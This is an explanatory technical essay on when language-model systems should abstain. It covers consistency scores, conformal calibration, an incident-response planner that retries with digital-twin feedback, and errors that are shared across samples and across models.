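Asking a model whether it is sure of its answer takes fewer tokens than comparing answers, and sometimes works better. Madhwal and colleagues found that this follow-up used 1.26 times as many tokens as a single answer, while comparing a direct answer with a stepwise one used 5.6 times as many and drawing eight samples used 6.5 times as many. For GPT-5.1 on CRAG, a set of factual questions, the follow-up had an AUROC of 0.74, against 0.67 for the comparison. Abstaining when either method indicated it raised the AUROC to 0.81. On most of the other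 question sets, the comparison did better than the follow-up.

A system can also draw fewer samples by stopping once the outcome is certain. If it needs at least eight matches out of ten, it can abstain after the third mismatch or act after the eighth match, and its decision will be the same as with all ten. Stopping earlier, based on a guess about the remaining samples, reduces computation further but changes some decisions. The operator would then have to recalibrate the threshold with that stopping rule.

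## What happens after the system abstains

After abstaining, a system can pass the question to a person, or it can gather more information and try again, as the incident-response planner of Hammar and colleagues does. A system that keeps trying usually acts in the end, so its errors depend on the whole series of attempts, whereas the limits described so far each cover a single decision.

### The planner's loop

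At each step of a recovery, the language model receives a description of the network, the security logs and the actions chosen so far. It proposes three actions and predicts how many more actions the recovery would need after each. If the predictions agree closely enough to pass the consistency threshold, the system picks the action with the lowest prediction and adds it to the plan.

When the system abstains, it seeks feedback on the candidate it withheld, for instance by running it in a digital twin (a virtual replica of the network) or asking a security expert. The system adds the feedback to the prompt, and the model proposes three new candidates. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model uses the new information without any change to its parameters.

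Suppose the model proposes wiping the infected server's disk, copying the disk or restoring the backup, and predicts 2, 3 and 5 further actions respectively. The score is about 0.25, so the system abstains. It tests wiping in the twin because that has the shortest prediction, and finds that wiping destroys the evidence. With this result in the prompt, all three new candidates might be to copy the disk, each with three further actions predicted. The score is then 1, so the system adds copying the disk to the plan without having tested either copying or restoring.

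The published algorithm sets no maximum number of attempts, although Hammar and colleagues suggest that an operator can interrupt the loop if it has not settled within 2 to 10 rounds. The operator receives the plan only after the model marks the task complete and planning ends. The system therefore chooses later steps without feedback on how earlier ones affected the real network.

Much depends on how well the model predicts outcomes. The same researchers analysed this for an earlier planner in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025). That planner also chose the candidate with the shortest predicted recovery, but it never abstained. They proved that it avoids useless actions if at least one candidate is useful and

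> δ > 2η × J × (J′ + 1)

Here δ is the least time a useful action saves, J and J′ are the longest true and predicted recovery times, and η measures the model's error in predicting what an action will do. If a useful action saves one step and no recovery takes more than six, η must be below 1/84. The model may then misplace at most 0.6% of the probability when it predicts the result of any action. A planner can work well without meeting this condition, but the proof does not cover a model with ordinary prediction errors.

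### Results on 25 incidents

Hammar and colleagues tested the new planner on logs of 25 incidents from four public datasets, including ransomware, denial-of-service attacks and multi-stage intrusions. They wrote the reference recovery plans by hand, using the datasets' records of each attack. Their model was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that they had trained further on 68,000 example incidents. They used the consistency threshold of 0.9 described earlier.

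The planner needed an average of 12.02 actions per recovery. The next best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, needed 16.21, about a third more. OpenAI's o3 and the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 did worse than Gemini. All three models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

Without the predictions and the feedback, the small model's average rose to 21 actions, more than Gemini needed. The feedback was a written explanation of why an action would or would not work. Hammar and colleagues do not say who or what wrote it, and if it drew on the reference plans, it gave the planner hints about the right answers. They describe no similar help for the larger models, so the comparison doesn't show which model would plan better with the same feedback.

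The average of 12.02 actions is also hard to reconcile with the reported rate of wrong actions. A complete recovery meets six conditions, and the prompt tells the model to choose an action that makes at least one more of them true. If every useful action did this, no recovery would need more than six useful actions, and an average plan would contain about six useless ones. But the reported hallucination probability is 2%, or about one wrong action in every four plans. Both figures could be right if many useful actions complete only part of a condition, such as cleaning one of several infected computers, or if failed recoveries raise the average, but the published details don't show whether either is the case.

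### Do the results fit a 5% limit?

Removing abstention raised the hallucination probability from 2% to 6%. These figures test the limit on wrong proposals only indirectly, through the formula for the odds that an action is wrong. By that formula, the fall from 6% to 2% with abstention means wrong proposals passed about 0.32 times as often as right ones. If 5% of wrong proposals passed, only 16% of right ones did, and the system would have needed nearly six feedback requests for every action it took.

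It made far fewer requests, a reported average of 2.24, of which about half (1.13) were unnecessary. Hammar and colleagues do not state whether these averages are per incident or per action, or how they decided that a request was unnecessary. If an unnecessary request is one where the system withheld a right proposal, then it withheld wrong proposals in the other 1.11, and the remaining figures follow from the 2% and the 12.02 actions.

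| | If the averages are per incident | If the averages are per action |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals withheld | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Wrong proposals acted on | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Pass rate of wrong proposals | 18% | 1.8% |
| Share of all proposals that were wrong | 9.5% | 35% |

Neither reading fits all the published figures. If the averages are per incident, the share of wrong proposals is fairly close to the 6% measured without abstention, but the pass rate is more than three times the limit. If the averages are per action, the pass rate is within the limit, but the model would have been wrong about six times as often as it was without abstention.

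The per-incident reading seems more likely, and the limit could fail in practice for reasons explained below. But the numbers are small. One run over 25 incidents has about 300 actions, so 2% is about six wrong actions, and the five runs behind the averages used the same incidents. Counting how many wrong proposals passed and how many didn't would test the limit directly.

### Feedback from a digital twin

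Two later projects built working digital twins. In *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, Gao, Li and Hammar (2026) replicated a network of five servers. Their system runs each candidate action in the replica, along with the later actions the model expects to take, and rejects any candidate that fails. A separate coding agent with access to reference actions judged that 22 of 150 generated actions (14.7%) failed to make the expected progress.

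With the twin, about 90% of recoveries succeeded in each of three attack scenarios. Two earlier methods, one of which planned ahead without checking its actions in a twin, succeeded in 50% to 65%. However, the researchers judged success in the same twin they had used to select the actions. If the real network runs a payroll service that the twin lacks, an action that breaks payroll would pass the check and also count as a success.

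*Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026) measures how much one round of feedback helps. A language model infers from the alerts what the attacker did, and a digital twin of 33 components replays the inferred attack. If the effects differ from those on the real network, the model receives the differences and revises its answer once. In the scenario with a novice attacker, the model identified a given attacker action in 50% of attempts on average before the revision and 60% after. With a more experienced attacker, the average rose from 76% to 87%.

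Most of the second gain came from one action, a known way to get administrator rights. The model identified it in 15% of attempts before the revision and 65% after. Feedback helped most where the replay exposed a specific mistake. After seeing the differences, the model still missed 40% of the novice's actions on average.

This system recovered from between 86% and 90% of the simulated attacks, again as judged in the twin. Planning took 80 to 107 minutes on average, while the chosen commands ran in less than two and a half minutes. Such long planning is much too slow for disconnecting a server while ransomware spreads, but it may be acceptable for rebuilding the server afterwards. The system also has a stopping rule that the planner of Hammar and colleagues lacks. If every candidate fails in the twin, the system takes no action and reports that planning has failed.

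### Whether the loop settles on a good action

A system can meet any limit on wrong actions by abstaining forever, so Hammar and colleagues also give conditions under which their loop must end. They treat each step of the recovery as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which someone chooses repeatedly among options and learns their value from the results. Regret is the total shortfall compared with choosing the best option every time. After K rounds, they show that the expected regret is at most

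> C √(|A| K ln K)

where |A| is the number of possible actions and C is a constant. This total grows more slowly than K, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. From this they conclude that the candidates will eventually all be the best action, which makes them consistent.

The bound is loose in the early rounds. Hammar and colleagues graph it with C set to 1 and |A| set to 10. If the best action saves one step and every proposal is useless, the regret after K rounds is K, which stays within this bound until round 35. Free-text actions can number far more than ten, which loosens the bound further. In the experiment, regret stopped growing after about eight rounds. The system made 2.24 requests on average, so it usually stopped well before that, as soon as its candidates agreed.

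The proof assumes that the model proposes each action with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. This is called Thompson sampling, and the probabilities form the posterior. Hammar and colleagues cite research that interprets in-context learning as approximately Bayesian, but their proof requires an exact match. Changing the temperature changes the model's probabilities but not the evidence, so the match could hold at one temperature at most.

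The system also picks the candidate with the best predicted outcome out of three. If the model proposes one action with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, and always predicts a shorter recovery for the first, the system selects the first 97% of the time. It therefore tests the second much less often than Thompson sampling would.

Other researchers deliberately add randomness when they use language models for bandit problems. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) describes methods that drop past rounds from the prompt at random and raise the temperature so that the model tries more options. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a similar method that uses random variation in the output as a substitute for uncertainty, without calculating a posterior. According to the survey, such methods often rely on improvised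 prompts and narrow experiments. Even if these methods work, that would not show that a model's ordinary samples follow the posterior.

The proof also requires unbiased feedback, meaning a number that on average equals the time the action saves. The experiment used written explanations instead. A digital twin can give numbers, but if it lacks part of the real network, it makes the same mistake every time, so repeating the test doesn't average the mistake out. The time saved also depends on the best choice of every later action, which neither a twin nor an expert can observe.

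Finally, the argument assumes that each step has a single best action. Unplugging the infected server and disabling its network port may be equally good, so the model could keep proposing both. The planner's score allows for this if the predicted times are close, but only if the model also makes the same prediction each time it considers the same action, an assumption the proof leaves out. Otherwise the system can keep abstaining even after the model has settled on one action.

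Even if all these premises held, the result would show only that the loop ends. The system acts on the first set of candidates that agree, and they may agree on a wrong action before the model has learned enough to find the right one.

### How retries add to the error

Suppose a threshold limits the pass rate of wrong proposals to κ, and the system makes up to K attempts at a question. If every proposal is wrong, the chance that one of them passes can be as high as Kκ. With a 5% limit and five attempts, this bound is 25%. If the attempts are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With ten attempts, the top of the range that Hammar and colleagues suggest, the bound is 50%. If the number of attempts is unlimited, a wrong proposal is almost certain to pass eventually.

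On most questions some proposals are right, and a right one may pass before a wrong one does. In case B of the earlier example, 60% of proposals were wrong. Of the wrong proposals, 5% passed, compared with 20% of the right ones. The next table shows what happens if that system tries again after each abstention and the feedback doesn't help.

| Maximum attempts | Acts rightly | Acts wrongly | Never acts |
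|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 3% | 89% |
| 5 | 32% | 12% | 56% |
| No maximum | 73% | 27% | 0% |

A system that keeps proposing answers until one passes acts on every question, so its joint error rate rises to its selective risk, 27%. Good feedback would make later proposals right more often, but the guarantee doesn't assume good feedback, so it doesn't account for this improvement.

All of this assumes that the 5% limit still holds on the second attempt. One reason to doubt this is that second attempts happen only on questions where the first candidates disagreed. These questions are probably harder than average, and the calibration set may contain few like them.

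The other reason is that the feedback changes the prompt. Hammar and colleagues describe collecting their 100 wrong proposals by giving the model example incidents, and they don't mention including earlier feedback. After an abstention, the prompt for all three candidates contains the same explanation. If the explanation is that blocking one address failed because the malware switched to another, all three may be to block the new address. They would agree because of the shared hint, even if it were misleading. Wrong proposals could then score above 0.9 much more than 5% of the time.

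An operator can address both problems by calibrating each attempt separately, using past cases that reached that attempt and including the feedback. To keep the total chance within 5% over five attempts, each would need a limit of 1%. With the ranking method, a 1% limit requires at least 99 wrong proposals for each attempt, which would be slow to collect for later attempts because they are rarer.

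### How errors add up over a plan

The risk of error also accumulates over long plans. If the joint error rate at each step is at most α, the chance of at least one wrong action in T steps is at most Tα. A 1% limit per step therefore allows up to a 12% chance of a wrong action over a 12-step plan. To hold the whole plan to 5%, each step would need a limit of about 0.42%, and conformal risk control would need at least 239 labelled cases to support that limit. Allowing five attempts at every step would raise the minimum to 1,199 cases.

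The true share of plans with at least one wrong action can be much lower than Tα, because errors often occur together. If 2% of actions are wrong and every plan has 12 actions, 100 plans contain 24 wrong actions. They could be spread across 24 plans or all fall in two. If errors were independent, about 22 plans would contain at least one.

Reliable confidence in each step doesn't give reliable confidence in the plan, because the steps can depend on each other. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, illustrate this with two steps that each succeed half the time, depending on the same coin toss. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 25%. But if both steps succeed on heads, the plan succeeds 50% of the time, and if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the plan never succeeds.

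They also measured the dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Successes tended to occur together, so multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated how often every step in a series succeeded. In their experiments with four models and up to 50 steps, the models' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

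Multiplying the steps' success rates also assumes that one failed step ruins the plan. Wiping a disk before copying it does ruin the plan, but needlessly searching the network a second time only causes a delay. As Lin and colleagues point out, the assumption fails for a system that can retry or replan after a mistake. An operator should therefore count plans with irreversible errors separately from plans with any error.

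### Calibrating a whole plan

Robotics researchers have a way to directly limit the error of an entire plan. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) had a language model list possible next steps for a robot and give each a probability. The robot keeps every step whose probability reaches a threshold. If only one remains, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

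Calibration uses complete tasks. Each past task's score is the lowest probability that the model gave to the right option at any step. If the right options in a three-step task had probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the task's score is 0.4. With 99 past tasks and a 25% limit on failure, the threshold is the 25th lowest score. A new task's score falls below it at most 25% of the time. Otherwise, the right option stays on the list at every step, so the robot either takes it or asks.

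The steps within a task can depend on each other in any way, because only the tasks need to be statistically alike. The limit doesn't grow with the number of steps. But a longer task has more steps that could score low, so the threshold falls and the robot asks for help more often.

In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted three toy foods according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. The target was 75% success, and the arm achieved 74%, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials. Labelling 400 calibration examples took people about four hours. The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step.

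Ren and colleagues also tried a score based on sampling. In single-step tasks, they asked the model to choose 20 times, with different examples in the prompt, and scored each option by the share of times the model chose it. In some cases the model never chose the right option, so that option scored zero, and asking for more help could not raise the success rate beyond a certain point. Multi-step calibration has also been used beyond sorting tasks. *CommCP* (2026) cites a system that uses it to decide when a robot exploring a building has seen enough to answer a question.

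The same idea could work for incident response. For each past incident, an operator would record the highest consistency score of any wrong proposal made during the recovery, then set the threshold by ranking these scores. During this calibration, an expert would replace each wrong proposal before the recovery continued. After an abstention in real use, the expert would replace the withheld proposal if it was wrong and approve it unchanged if it was right. Real recoveries would then follow the same path as the calibration ones up to the first wrong action. Limiting incidents that contain a wrong action to 5% requires at least 19 past incidents. With exactly 19, the threshold would be the highest recorded score, so if one wrong proposal had scored 1, the system would never act.

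This design replaces the feedback loop with an expert's answer. A planner that retries is harder to calibrate, because the threshold determines when it abstains and therefore what feedback enters its prompt. The operator would have to run the complete planner on past incidents at each candidate threshold and apply *Learn then Test* to the share of incidents with a wrong action. Even with a single candidate threshold, the operator would need 59 incidents without an error to show with 95% confidence that this share is below 5%, and the experiment had only 25 incidents.

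## When all the samples agree and are wrong

Suppose a system samples three recommendations for the infected server, and all three are to wipe the disk before copying it. Each time, the model also predicts that the recovery will take five more actions. Every consistency score described so far shows full agreement, so the system acts and destroys the evidence.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this kind of mistake a self-consistent error. By their definition, an error is self-consistent when the model's greedy answer is wrong and every randomly sampled answer means the same thing. They drew 15 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 and treated two answers as the same if each implied the other.

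A score based only on agreement is the same for a unanimous wrong answer as for a unanimous right one, so any threshold either lets both through or withholds both. Drawing more samples exposes some of these errors, but only if the model has a reasonable chance of giving another answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, three samples will all match it about half the time, but 15 samples will all match it only 3.5% of the time. If the model gives that answer 99% of the time, all 15 samples will still match it in 86% of cases.

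### The effect on the threshold

Under the rank method, the system can never act if too many past wrong proposals have the maximum score. In the earlier example, which had 100 wrong proposals and a 5% limit on the pass rate, one more unanimous error would have stopped the system from ever acting. With a large calibration set, this happens whenever the share of wrong proposals that are unanimous exceeds the limit κ.

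An operator could avoid this by acting on a random selection of unanimous proposals. If 20% of wrong proposals are unanimous and the limit is 5%, the system would act on one unanimous proposal in four. The limit would hold, but the system would also withhold three quarters of the right unanimous proposals, and its selective risk would be the same as if it acted on all of them.

The other two error rates have a similar problem. When the system acts only on unanimous proposals, its joint error rate is the share of all questions with a unanimous wrong answer, and its selective risk is the share of unanimous answers that are wrong. If either rate is still above its target, the only stricter setting is to abstain on every question, which keeps the guarantees valid but makes the system useless.

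### How common these errors are

Tan and colleagues counted errors for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. The self-consistent share of all errors therefore grows with model size. For example, if a small model makes 300 inconsistent errors and 50 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 60 inconsistent errors and 50 self-consistent ones, the share rises from 14% to 45%, even though the larger model is much more accurate.

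They also measured how well several methods detect each kind of error in four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROC over the four models and two question sets.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
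| Probe (a classifier trained on the model's activations) | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy can do worse than chance here because the samples agree completely on every self-consistent error but only on some of the right answers. A right answer can therefore at most tie with one of these errors. The few values above 0.5 probably arise because the researchers calculated entropy from ten samples but classified the errors using 15.

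Samples can also be wrong when most, but not all, of them agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed results from 53 people on a graduate course, who each drew 50 answers per question from OpenAI models. On GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the results, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which reached this level of agreement in 62% of the results, with 36% of those majority answers wrong.

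From these figures, about 71% of GPT-4.1's wrong answers had at least 80% agreement, compared with 83% of its right ones. A system that answered whenever agreement reached 80% would withhold only 29% of the wrong answers. Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of three Claude models on 48 of the questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of them and was wrong on 36% of those, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers. Opus 4.7 got only 58% of the 48 questions right, surprisingly low for such a strong model. Some of the apparent errors may come from the test itself, since Ding found questions that seemed ambiguous or had a wrong answer listed as correct.

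Most research on self-consistent errors has used models far weaker than today's best. In the most recent data, from Kelly and colleagues, nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors at its highest setting were on questions it got wrong all four times. That fits the trend Tan and colleagues found, although the four wrong answers to a question may have differed.

### The role of preference training

One possible cause is the way developers train chatbots. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then usually train it on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning), and often on people's preferences between pairs of responses. Direct preference optimization, a common method for this last stage, raises the probability of the preferred responses relative to the rejected ones. This can concentrate probability on a single answer, even a wrong one.

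Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions about common misconceptions and grouped similar answers. All ten fell into one group on 28.5% of questions for the tuned version of Qwen3-14B, but only 1.0% for its base version. Changing the sampling settings did not remove the effect. In a smaller test, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 only reduced the share of questions with a single group from 62% to 38%.

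The share was much lower in other families, at 5.5% for a tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 1.0% for a tuned Mistral model with 7 billion. Liu also compared training stages in two families whose developers publish intermediate versions. In one, the share rose from zero in the base model to 1.5% (three of 200 questions) after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% (eight questions) after preference optimization. In the other, it was zero after the first two stages and 0.5% after the last. Preference training can therefore reduce variety, but the amount depends on how developers do it. Qwen's developers do not publish the intermediate versions, so outsiders cannot tell which stage caused the much larger drop in their model.

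The figure of 28.5% also depends heavily on how Liu compared answers. The main test counted two answers as similar if they shared enough pairs of adjacent letters. When Liu instead tested whether the answers implied each other, as Tan and colleagues did, only 6% to 9% of the same questions had all their answers in a single group. Liu also limited answers to 40 tokens. On 50 of the questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens reduced the share with a single group from 32% to 8%. Tuning makes a model's style more uniform, so part of the difference from the base model may be in wording. Liu's figures also include right answers, and a model that knows the answer should give it every time.

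### Unanimous answers to medical questions

The medical study by Wang and colleagues examines unanimous errors in the most detail. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, gives eight answers to a multiple-choice question, each with reasons. If the answers differ, the system retrieves medical documents about the disputed points and the model answers again. The process stops when all eight answers agree or after eight rounds.

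On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the answers agreed in the first round on 746 questions (59%). Of these, 100 (13.4%) were wrong. A system that relied only on agreement could not bring its selective risk below 13.4%, or its joint error rate below 7.9% (59% of 13.4%), unless it abstained on every question. On expert-level questions from another set, the eight answers agreed in the first round 29% of the time, and 79.0% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

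Later agreement was weaker evidence. By the fourth round, 58.2% of the answers on which the system settled were wrong. From the second round on, the prompt included an instruction to respond "towards lower entropy", which encourages agreement whether or not the answer is right. The system stops at unanimity, so the final vote looks the same whenever the answers converge, and its AUROC was only 0.51, compared with 0.68 for the first-round vote. Combining 34 measurements of how the answers and retrieved documents changed over the rounds raised that only to 0.70.

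To separate right answers from wrong ones within the unanimous group, the researchers challenged the model's answers. The model wrote two to four search queries for evidence against its answer. The system retrieved up to eight documents, and the model answered eight more times with these documents in the prompt. The researchers instructed it to take the challenge seriously but change its answer only if the evidence warranted it.

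The majority moved away from the original answer on 14.0% of the wrong unanimous answers and 4.2% of the right ones. Wang and colleagues then repeated the test with parts of it removed or replaced:

| What the model received | Wrong answers changed | Right answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-evidence and an instruction to re-examine the answer | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| The instruction alone | 0% | 0% |
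| The instruction and irrelevant documents | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Counter-evidence and a neutral instruction | 12.0% | 3.6% |

The content of the documents therefore caused most of the changes. But right answers were much more common than wrong ones, so withholding every answer that changed would remove 14 wrong answers and about 27 right ones. The error rate among the rest would fall only from 13.4% to 12.2%. Counting how many of the eight new answers keep the original choice gives a finer score, with an AUROC of 0.64. The test is also slow, adding a median of 114 seconds to the 72 seconds needed to produce the answers. Some models change their answers more easily. Llama-3.1-8B changed 54.2% of its wrong unanimous answers, but also 28.3% of its right ones.

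A second check compared the reasons. The eight explanations for a correct answer should cite the same facts, whereas those for a wrong answer may each give a different made-up justification. The researchers extracted the concluding claims from each explanation and used another model to estimate how far the claims implied one another. This check separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59. Combining it with the counter-evidence test gave an AUROC of 0.685.

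Wang and colleagues used that combined score for the calibration described earlier, in which the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions with a selective risk of 9.0%, against a target of 15%. About 81% of the answers it withheld were right, so it could have answered every unanimous question and still met the target. It withheld so many mainly because the calibration set, half of the 746 questions, was too small to prove this. With 875 calibration questions, it answered 89%.

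The larger calibration set also made a 10% error target possible. The system then answered 22% of the unanimous questions, and 6.5% of those answers were wrong. This is better evidence for the score, because answering every question would have missed the target. All of these results come from multiple-choice questions and models with about 8 billion parameters.

### Asking a second model

Any remedy has to separate the unanimous answers that are more likely to be wrong from those that are less likely to be. A second model may do this if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B consistently gave that answer to only 9.6%.

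Suppose 13.4% of a model's unanimous answers are wrong, and the system acts on a unanimous answer only when a second model agrees with it. Suppose also that the second model agrees with 90% of the right answers. If it repeats 9.6% of the wrong ones, the selective risk falls from 13.4% to 1.6%. If it repeats half of the wrong ones, the risk falls only to 7.9%.

For their own detector, Tan and colleagues had the second model read the first model's answer and trained a probe on the second model's activations, rather than comparing the two models' answers. For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a probe on the model itself detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.83, and adding a probe on Llama-3.1-70B raised this to 0.88. The larger model's probe reached 0.87 on its own, so most of the benefit came from having a more capable model read the answer. An operator with access to the larger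 model might do better to have it answer the question. Adding a probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama instead raised the AUROC only to 0.85. The method also requires labelled answers for training and access to the models' internals.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measured uncertainty using only the text of the answers. They took two responses from each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, instead of ten from one model. Their score adds the variation within one model's responses to the disagreement between that model and the others. The models disagreed more on wrong answers mainly when the first model's own samples agreed, which is when the extra information is most useful. The score improved abstention across ten tasks compared with sampling one model, and it worked best when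 a question had a single right answer.

### When different models make the same mistakes

Other studies found much more overlap than 9.6%. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they often chose the same wrong option. If they chose among the wrong options at random, they would match one time in three. Models from the same developer agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same wrong answer on 10 of 14 questions that both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

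Question format explains part of the difference. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, and its author may have made one deliberately tempting, whereas free-text answers can be wrong in many ways. The 9.6% also counts only errors that the second model repeats consistently, so a single answer from it would match more often.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

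> both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models are wrong on 10% and 5% of false claims, and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on 0.5% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, this rises to about 2.5%, so the less accurate model would miss half of the other's errors.

Common advice is to choose a second model from another developer. The researchers tested this on 15 open models of up to 405 billion parameters. In one version of their experiment, the average correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' error rates made more difference, so an accurate second model may be a better choice than an unrelated but weaker one. These were true-or-false judgements, in which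 two models that are both wrong always agree.

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged about 1,000 items, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.39. The number of independent votes that k correlated models provide is roughly

> k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

which comes to 2.2 for the nine. All nine were right on 290 items and wrong on 51, whereas independent errors would have made them all wrong on fewer than one. Even when nine models agreed unanimously, up to 15% of their answers (51 of 341) could therefore have been wrong.

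Pairwise correlations between models' errors also do not determine how often all the models are wrong together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and the errors of every pair are independent. If the third model is wrong exactly when just one of the other two is wrong, all three are never wrong together. If it is wrong exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong together on a quarter of the questions.

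In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems and on 12.7% of GPQA questions asked without answer options. No vote among these models, or rule for choosing one of them, can be right on those questions. The mathematics figure represents only 17 failed problems, so the true rate could be between 3% and 8%. A system that can abstain may still avoid these errors, because the 67 wrong answers can all differ. Chen counted only whether answers were wrong, so the share of questions on which all the models gave the same wrong answer can be no higher than the failure rates above.

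### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine several models in a way that limits the influence of an unreliable minority. The operator chooses how many of the k models to treat as safe, s, and a maximum number of rounds, R. In each round, the system picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It then looks up the probability that every model gives to that answer, and accepts the answer with probability

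> (average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

If the system accepts no answer in R rounds, it abstains. It will rarely accept an answer that is likely under only one model, even though it has no information about which models are safe.

Suppose one of three models recommends wiping the infected server's disk with probability 0.9 and copying it first with probability 0.1, while the other two each recommend wiping with probability 0.02 and copying first with probability 0.98. Following a randomly chosen model would wipe the disk without a copy 31% of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 and one round recommends wiping 2% of the time, recommends copying first 54% of the time and abstains the other 44%. With three rounds, it recommends wiping 3% of the time, recommends copying first 88% of the time and abstains 9% of the time.

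The researchers prove that the chance of a bad answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. In this example, that limit is 6% with three rounds. The proof holds without anyone defining a bad answer in advance. But if all three models recommended wiping with probability 0.9, the system would recommend it 90% of the time. The method therefore protects against errors that a minority of models make, but not errors they all share.

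The method also needs each model's probability for the exact text. Two good models may word a long answer so differently that each gives the other's version a negligible probability, and the system then nearly always abstains. The method is better suited to short answers or a choice from a fixed list of actions. The published experiments used artificial data and images with hidden messages, and did not test wrong advice. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), reports that an attacker who controls the unsafe models can greatly weaken the protection, and proposes excluding models that appear unsafe for a particular task.

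### Token probabilities and changed questions

A model can give the same answer every time while assigning lower probability to some of its tokens. On questions where all ten samples fell into one group, Liu found an AUROC of 0.60 for average token uncertainty. In the medical study, average token probability reached 0.68 on the unanimous answers. The counter-evidence test and the check of reasons together reached 0.685, and adding average token probability raised this to 0.73. This average takes almost no computation where a provider gives access to token probabilities. On all the medical questions, however, it did worse than chance, at 0.40, so it would have to be calibrated for the unanimous group alone.

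Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, use the scores a model computes before they are converted into probabilities. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 have the same probabilities as two with scores of 12 and 11. The size of the scores may contain information about confidence that the probabilities lose. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) instead proposes a detector based on gradients, which measure how strongly a model's output responds to small changes. Many commercial providers do not give customers the access these methods need.

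Changing the question can also turn false agreement into disagreement. Ding tested 48 questions with the answer options in their original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content in all three orders on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's on 35%. Some of the agreement therefore came from an option's position. An operator who uses multiple-choice prompts could shuffle the options for every sample at no extra cost.

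For factual claims, a system can also ask the model about the opposite claim. If the model labels both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72" as true, one of those answers must be wrong, and the system can detect this without doing the arithmetic. Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared, depending on the question set. The check misses an error when the model consistently labels the false claim true and its opposite false.

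### Evidence from outside the models

If every model has learned the same misconception, only outside evidence can expose it. Huang notes that a model that writes questions to check its own answer still relies on the same knowledge. Retrieved documents can also share an error, since several may be copies of one article. A system should therefore track where each passage came from and count copies as one source.

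In incident response, the planner gets feedback on its candidate actions only when they disagree. If all three candidates are to wipe the disk, that action goes untested. An operator could require a trial in the digital twin, or a person's approval, before every irreversible action, even when the samples agree. A trial would catch this mistake if it checks whether the evidence on the disk survives.

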